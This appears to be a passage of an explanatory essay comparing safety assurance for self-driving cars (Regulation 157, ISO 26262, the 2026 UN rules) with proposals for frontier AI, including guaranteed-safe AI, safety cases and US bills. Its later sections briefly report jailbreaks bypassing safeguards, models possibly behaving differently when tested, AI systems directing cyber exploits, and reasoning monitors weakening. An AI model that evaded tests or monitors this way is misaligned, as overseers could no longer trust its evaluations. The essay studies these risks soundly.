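The perfect scores are weak evidence of accuracy, because the recordings contained no crashes and a model that called every cut-in preventable would also have scored 99 out of 99. Even if the sample were representative, the formula for failure-free trials would only support an error rate below about 3%. The study does show that the original pass mark was too lenient, and the UN added the fuzzy model to the regulation as its second driver model. Later comparisons with real drivers in dangerous situations found that neither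 of the UN's models behaves like the competent and careful driver it is supposed to represent.

Mattas and colleagues also warned that performance requirements like these get harder to set as automated driving becomes more complex. An engineer can write equations for the few kinds of danger a lane-keeping system encounters on a motorway, but a robotaxi in a city encounters many more.

### Audit, simulation, track and road

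Approval under Regulation 157 requires more than passing the cut-in tests. The UN later developed the regulation's combination of evidence into the New Assessment/Test Method, which has five parts: an audit, simulation, track tests, road tests and reports from vehicles in service. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* describes the method as a forerunner of the global rules adopted in 2026.

In the audit, the manufacturer explains how the system works, what could go wrong and how the design deals with it. It must show that the system is no riskier than a manually driven car, overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The authority spot-checks selected hazards and examines how the company manages safety. For software, the manufacturer must outline the architecture, identify the design methods and tools it used, and show how it worked out the system's logic. The manufacturer could offer a formal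 proof here, but the audit rules do not mention formal methods.

The authority must also simulate a fault in at least one unit and check how the car responds. It does not test several faults at once, so its tests would not reveal a common cause that disables two units together.

On the track, the authority chooses the speeds, positions and other details of each test, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune its car to a known list of tests. The authority must include difficult cases and, where they exist, some in which a collision is unavoidable, to check that the car doesn't behave unreasonably in them. Road tests then expose the car to unscripted traffic.

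A test track can reproduce only a few of the 1,080 combinations that Mattas and colleagues ran for each pair of speeds, so manufacturers may use simulation for situations that are hard to create physically. They must show that the simulator is valid for those situations by comparing its results with physical tests, and they must still carry out the track and road tests that the regulation prescribes.

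In the worked cut-in, the car avoids the collision by 17 centimetres under the formula. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a simulator that understated the reaction time by 0.02 seconds would report a pass for a car that would crash. How testers describe a scenario can also affect the result. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) shows, using the same four models, that the effect of this choice depends on the system under test.

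After approval, the manufacturer must monitor crashes and other incidents, report critical ones to the authority and fix any safety gaps. The authority can learn from these reports if its approval was a mistake.

### How ISO 26262 treats formal verification

The auditors must be competent in ISO 26262, the international standard for preventing dangerous faults in road vehicles' electrical and electronic systems. They must also know its companion standard, ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as a camera system misidentifying a white lorry as sky.

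ISO 26262 sorts hazards into four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, from A to D, with D the most demanding. *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* explains that the level determines which measures apply. For checking individual software units, the standard's 2018 edition recommends formal verification at levels C and D and makes no recommendation for or against it at A and B. At C and D, it gives inspection and static code analysis a stronger rating, "highly recommended".

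The developer has to choose a suitable combination of methods and may use some that ISO 26262 does not list. A company can therefore develop level D braking software without proving anything about it. A company that does want to use proof gets less guidance than an aircraft manufacturer. DO-333 sets out what an applicant must supply before a proof can replace a test, whereas ISO 26262 lists formal verification as one method among several and does not set out such conditions.

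Some of this software is well suited to formal proof. Once the car has measured the gap and the speeds, the cut-in rule needs only a few lines of arithmetic, and a tool could check those lines for every possible measurement. It is harder to show that the measurements are right. That problem falls largely under ISO 21448, and manufacturers mostly address it with data and tests.

### The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles

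Regulation 157 is written for vehicles with a driver available. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that can operate without one, such as driverless shuttles. It is binding EU law, and the current consolidated version dates from March 2026.

The European Commission's rules apply the UN's mix of evidence to a wider range of driving. They set criteria for assessing the manufacturer's safety concept, the traffic scenarios to consider, the results of simulation and the reporting of incidents in use. As adopted in 2022, they also suggested an overall target of one death per ten million hours of operation, though not as a fixed limit.

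Demonstrating that level of safety by testing alone would take 30 million hours without a death, according to the formula for failure-free trials, or about 34 years for a hundred vehicles running day and night. The authority therefore has to rely on the audit, the simulations and a limited number of tests.

Because so much depends on simulation, the EU rules require a separate assessment of its credibility. The manufacturer has to establish what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need and whether it suits the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. This assessment is fuller than the one under Regulation 157, which mainly requires a comparison with physical tests. The model used in a formal proof would need the same scrutiny.

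### The global rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two parallel texts. One is a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement, for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The other is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement, which also includes countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The second text is binding in a country only after that country puts it into national law.

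The UN Regulation, number 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. Regulation 157 entered into force seven months after its adoption in June 2020. On the same timetable, Regulation 185 would enter into force in January 2027.

The new rules rely much less on fixed pass marks. The manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and present a safety case. It must also monitor and report on vehicles in service. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this approach with a single performance threshold. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules depended more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

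This follows from the wider scope, since nobody could write a cut-in formula for every situation a driverless taxi might meet. But it also gives the authority more to judge. Under Regulation 157, an inspector can measure a gap and say whether the car should have avoided the collision. With a safety case, the inspector has to decide whether an argument is convincing, and two authorities may disagree. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) presents a shared method of validation as one of the main benefits, so such disagreements would undermine part of the rules' purpose.

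Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* describes the safety case in the January draft as a set of claims, arguments and evidence. A manufacturer could use a proof as evidence for a narrow claim, such as that the emergency-braking command always overrides the accelerator. Published summaries of the rules and their draft guidance mention simulation, physical tests and safety management, but not formal methods.

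They are more specific about simulation. An amendment proposed shortly before adoption, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. seL4's developers similarly list the assumptions behind their proof.

Guidance on how to apply the rules was still in draft in summer 2026, with a revised version due in September. The guidance is meant to explain the requirements without adding any. A new working group is due to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs lists the safety-case provisions on the group's agenda. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but called them the beginning of an evolving framework, not "the definitive validation of this technology" (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)).

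Countries may also go further than the UN text. China told the UN working party in January that its national regulation would build on the global draft with more detailed provisions. In the United States, NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft and how it might relate to future American rules.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a vehicle to be authorised as self-driving, in addition to vehicle approval. To be authorised, it must be able to drive itself safely and legally without a person monitoring it. A company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and it keeps that responsibility after authorisation.

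The Act requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles. The principles must be designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer overall through their use. This standard is close to the UN's benchmark, but the Act has no equations defining a careful and competent driver. It leaves the detailed requirements for authorisation to regulations. The government planned to have these working in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services available from spring 2026.

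The Act does not prescribe simulation, a number of test miles or formal proof. The government's code of practice for trials already recommends that organisations prepare a safety case and publish a shortened version. The code is guidance, and developers can decide whether to include proofs.

Under the Act, a company can commit a criminal offence by giving the authorities false safety information or withholding information it was required to give. The penalties are heavier if somebody is killed or seriously injured. If a manufacturer told the authority that its braking software was proved correct but hid test results showing that the brakes responded more slowly than the proof assumed, the proof would not be a defence.

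## What has been proposed for frontier AI on these precedents

Reactor shutdown software performs one task and a self-driving car only drives, but a frontier model responds to almost any request, so nobody can list the correct responses in advance. Some researchers still want developers to prove a numerical limit on the harm an AI system could do, and others want them to write safety cases like those for nuclear plants. For now, developers rely mainly on tests, and the main bills before the US Congress would bring in outside examiners without requiring proof.

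### A proof about a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out an ambitious plan for using formal proof in AI safety. They argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to supply evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety. One co-author, Clark Barrett, had helped build Reluplex, the tool that checked the ACAS Xu networks.

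The guarantee would have three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces evidence, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. This evidence may be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does.

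The world model makes it possible to prove claims about the consequences of an AI's outputs. Suppose an AI recommends doses of a drug. An analyst who knew nothing about medicine could prove that it never recommends more than 40 milligrams. Proving that it never poisons anyone would also require a model of what 40 milligrams does to a patient with failing kidneys.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

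| Part | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | No model needed, because the property holds in every possible world |
| Safety specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything that people might want, in all contexts |
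| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | A sound limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

On the verifier scale, a standardised set of track tests for cars would count as level 2. A proof that met DO-333's conditions would reach level 9, but only for the property it covered. According to the paper, a strong guarantee needs level 8 or above.

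Some of their examples are much less ambitious. An AI could translate an old C program into Rust, with a proof that both versions do the same thing. The old program serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one, but the translation would also copy any mistakes in what the program does. They also suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A proof could show that the machine refuses every sequence on a list, but biologists would still have to decide what belongs on the list.

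### How far the engineering precedents go

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices go through exceptionally rigorous certification, and argue that equally dangerous AI systems should meet standards at least as strict. This is a good argument for demanding strong evidence but a weaker one for demanding proof, because nuclear and aviation regulators have relied heavily on tests, reviews and backup equipment even where they accepted some proofs.

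Bridges are a closer match. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. An engineer who calculates the load on a beam before construction is reasoning from a model, as the plan requires. But the engineer knows roughly what will cross the bridge, and the drivers are not trying to find its weakest beam.

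Max Tegmark, another co-author, argued in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them. But drug companies get their bounds by giving the drug to patients in trials and counting the side effects. The comparison therefore supports requiring AI developers to produce such bounds, which could come from tests instead of formal proof.

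The paper's case against relying on tests is stronger. OpenAI and others evaluated ChatGPT for several months before its release, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day. Statistical testing assumes that future inputs will resemble the test inputs, but attackers look for inputs that don't. Suppose one prompt in ten million gets past a model's safeguards. A tester who tries a million random prompts has about a 90% chance of finding none that work. An attacker searches for one deliberately, and once someone publishes a prompt that works, anyone can use it.

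A frontier model might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Engineers at Darlington did not have to worry that the shutdown program would detect a simulated accident and respond better than it would to a real one. If a model did this, running more tests would reveal little more about how it behaves outside them, because it could recognise those tests too.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

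The main objection to the plan concerns the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argued that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which Dickson thought would be very difficult to obtain. Dickson was puzzled that leading advocates of formal verification for AI had mostly dismissed these limits, which engineers have understood for decades.

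The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that some proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues do include among their examples an AI that diagnoses illness, with a model of the human body as its world model.

Omohundro, who co-wrote the plan, replied to Dickson by accepting most of the specific criticisms but drew a different conclusion. Omohundro expects AI to become much better at mathematics over the next decade, while defenders face much more powerful adversaries. If so, the slow uptake of formal methods in the past would be a poor guide to their future use. Another defence of the plan relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that holds wherever a set of axioms holds can be proved from those axioms. The theorem does not answer Dickson's objection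 that nobody has the axioms.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* contains replies of its own. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and a footnote shows how. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe for n steps in the model will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

An AI agent that acts once a second takes 86,400 steps in a day. If the world model is wrong once in a million steps, the guarantee for the day is only about 92%. To raise it to 99.9%, the model must be wrong at most about once in 86 million steps. By the formula for failure-free trials, supporting that error rate with 95% confidence would require checking about 260 million steps, or more than eight years of a single agent's running, without finding an error.

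So the plan still requires testing, but moves much of it from the AI to the world model. This could be worthwhile, since developers replace their AI models every few months and could keep the same world model. But a new AI's actions may lead to situations in which nobody has checked the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues say developers should assume this will happen, because powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations.

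They also point out that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably. If AI can become that powerful, they argue, it is reasonable to assume that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This inference seems hasty, because an AI that breaks into a company's network needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a proof of safety has to cover every way the harm could happen.

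Finally, they reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The developers of seL4 say the same about their own list of assumptions. But a list is useful only if it is short enough for somebody to check, and an AI that advises millions of people depends on far more facts than an operating-system kernel does.

People are the hardest part of the world to model. The paper suggests specifying a set of things a person might do and proving the system safe for all of them. Mobileye had to make a similar choice when it decided how hard to assume the car ahead might brake. A wide set gives a strong guarantee but leaves the AI able to do very little. If the set includes anything a user might do with an answer, a chatbot could provably avoid contributing to harm only by refusing to reply.

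### Safety cases for what a model cannot do

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers make a safety case, an argument that their system is safe. It has four components: the objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. Developers could use it to decide whether to release a model, and regulators could use it to check compliance. Developers would choose the methods that suit their system, which could include a formal proof but would not have to.

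Buhl and colleagues thought that developers could argue from inability for the models of 2024, meaning that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) helped develop this idea into a safety case template for cyberattack risks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes how the developer works out the ways a model could help an attacker, chooses test tasks that stand in for those kinds of help, and then reports how the model performs on them.

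Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model attempts 50 such tasks and fails them all. Testers can then be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 6%. At a 6% success rate, an attacker would be almost certain to succeed at least once in 100 attempts. To show with the same confidence that 100 attempts have less than a 1% chance of producing a success, testers would need about 30,000 failures in a row.

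The evidence can also go out of date without retraining. The template cites research on how much developers can improve an AI's capabilities without expensive retraining, for example by giving it better tools. A case based on inability therefore has to specify which tools the model had during testing, much as a case for a self-driving car has to specify its operational design domain.

By 2026, the inability argument was no longer credible for the leading models' cyber skills. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems (Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*). Buhl and colleagues had expected developers of more dangerous models to argue instead that their safeguards are effective, or that the model will not use its capabilities to cause a catastrophe. Both claims are harder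 to test than inability, because an attacker may defeat the safeguards and a model may behave differently during testing.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's warnings

Two specialists from the earlier cases, Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and John Rushby, have examined these proposals. Bloomfield co-wrote the 1998 report for Britain's nuclear safety advisers and commented on a draft of the cyber template. Rushby analysed the certification of aircraft software. Their *Assurance 2.0* (2020) had already proposed that each step in a safety argument should be deductive, meaning that if the supporting claims are true, the conclusion must be too. They acknowledged that this can require additional evidence.

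By their rule, the argument in the cyber example is incomplete, because "the model failed 50 tasks" does not imply "the model cannot help with an attack". The developer would also have to show that any model able to help with an attack could do at least one of the tasks, and that the testers had drawn out everything the model could do. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the second is especially hard to support.

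Bloomfield and Rushby later applied their experience to frontier AI in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, a paper for the UK AI Safety Institute's 2024 conference on frontier AI safety frameworks. They worried that developers drew the system's boundary too narrowly. A model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous once a customer connects it to a company's email and payment systems. They also thought that developers had not said clearly enough which risks are tolerable. Finally, they thought that assurance methods lacked theories linking the evidence to the system's behaviour, a complaint Adelard had already made about conventional nuclear software.

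They also warned that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday systems, and that everyday methods do not scale up to provide it. The cyber example supports them, since its 6% limit is about 600 times the one failure in 10,000 demands that Britain's nuclear advisers treated as the lowest failure rate anyone could claim for software. Specialists in conventional safety cases have continued this criticism, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) calls for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI.

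### What developers' evidence rests on

The evidence that developers publish comes mainly from evaluations and monitoring, and outsiders have limited influence over it. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* complained that safety claims about AI still relied entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they had chosen.

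Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are an example of how developers test such protections. The company uses classifiers, programs that try to detect and block dangerous requests, and runs bug bounties that pay outsiders who find ways past them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding these weaknesses that was at least as good as the hundreds of bounty participants combined. It reported reaching the goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties held between April and September.

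Such a comparison shows that the search is good, but not how many weaknesses remain. An assessor could estimate that number from the overlap between the two sets of findings. Suppose the automated system finds 50 weaknesses and the outsiders find 40, with 20 in common. The system has then found half of what the outsiders found. If it found half of all the weaknesses, there are about 100 in total, and 30 are still unknown. The true number is probably higher, because both searches tend to find the easy ones.

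Developers also monitor models by reading the reasoning the models write out before answering. Lindsey describes a growing concern that this will work less well as models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A safety case that relied on reading one model's reasoning might therefore not hold for a newer model.

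### Proofs by AI and proofs about AI

Proving has advanced more by 2026 than any other part of the Guaranteed Safe AI plan. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested training AI systems on the mathematical literature until they could do much of the expert work. AI systems now write machine-checked proofs that run to millions of lines, so an inspection like Darlington's, where people did the proofs by hand, should cost far less.

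Even if proofs become easier to produce, they still need a specification. A famous mathematical conjecture can usually be stated in a few lines, and mathematicians agree on the wording long before anyone proves it. Nobody has an agreed statement of what it means for a chatbot never to give harmful advice. AI can help by proposing specifications and finding cases in which they conflict. If one version of "never delete the user's work" allows an agent to overwrite a file and another forbids it, an AI could point out the difference, but people would still have to choose between them.

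An AI that searches for any proof the checker will accept may also find a flaw in the checker, like the one that let Lean accept a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker can be as short as a few hundred lines of human-written code, which people can review carefully. Regulators who accept AI-written proofs as evidence would have good reason to require such a checker.

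Most of these proofs are about what the AI has produced, not the AI itself, and that can be enough. If an AI writes a program to control a valve, an engineer can verify the program without understanding the AI, and Dalrymple and colleagues designed their approach to allow this. This kind of proof works less well for an AI that gives advice in ordinary language or acts for hours on somebody's behalf, because there is no separate program to verify beforehand.

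To prove something about the AI itself, researchers would probably need to know how it works inside. Tegmark's talk described a toy example in which researchers trained a network to add numbers, used an automated tool to convert what it had learned into Python code, and proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. Frontier models are vastly larger, and their tasks are much harder to specify than addition.

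Progress on understanding neural networks has been slower than researchers hoped. For years Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to explain their mechanisms completely. In December 2026 Lindsey reported that this had proven difficult and that the team had turned to safety work likely to produce results within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic now uses tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

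Cammarata (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If that is right, it removes one obstacle to proof, but a large one remains. The Darlington teams worked out the exact function each routine computed, whereas a description of a neuron as responding to, say, questions about chemistry is useful to an investigator but too imprecise for a theorem.

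### What the EU and the US bills ask for

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can comply by evaluating their models, writing a framework for managing severe risks and reporting on each model, but neither the Act nor the code requires formal proof.

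No comparable US federal law exists, but members of Congress have proposed three detailed bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes how they differ.

| Bill | Who would examine the model | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards, with tests before internal or public use |
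| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers must get approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | An evaluation regime, but no binding federal safety standards |

"Verification" in these bills means assessment by outsiders, not mathematical proof. The MONITOR Act is the closest to aircraft certification because it requires approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight during development, powers that none of the older regimes needed.

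The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also want developers to carry more of the burden of showing that their systems are safe. Announcing the outline in November, Representative Celeste Maloy said that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the bill, government standards would largely determine what evidence is enough. If those standards described only tests, a developer with a proof would have to persuade officials case by case, as a reactor designer must under the NRC's exemption. Aviation avoided this problem with DO-333, its supplement on formal methods.

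Writing such standards takes time, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not apply until 18 months after it became law. But Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, who will have to judge the companies' evidence before Congress has decided what that evidence should be.
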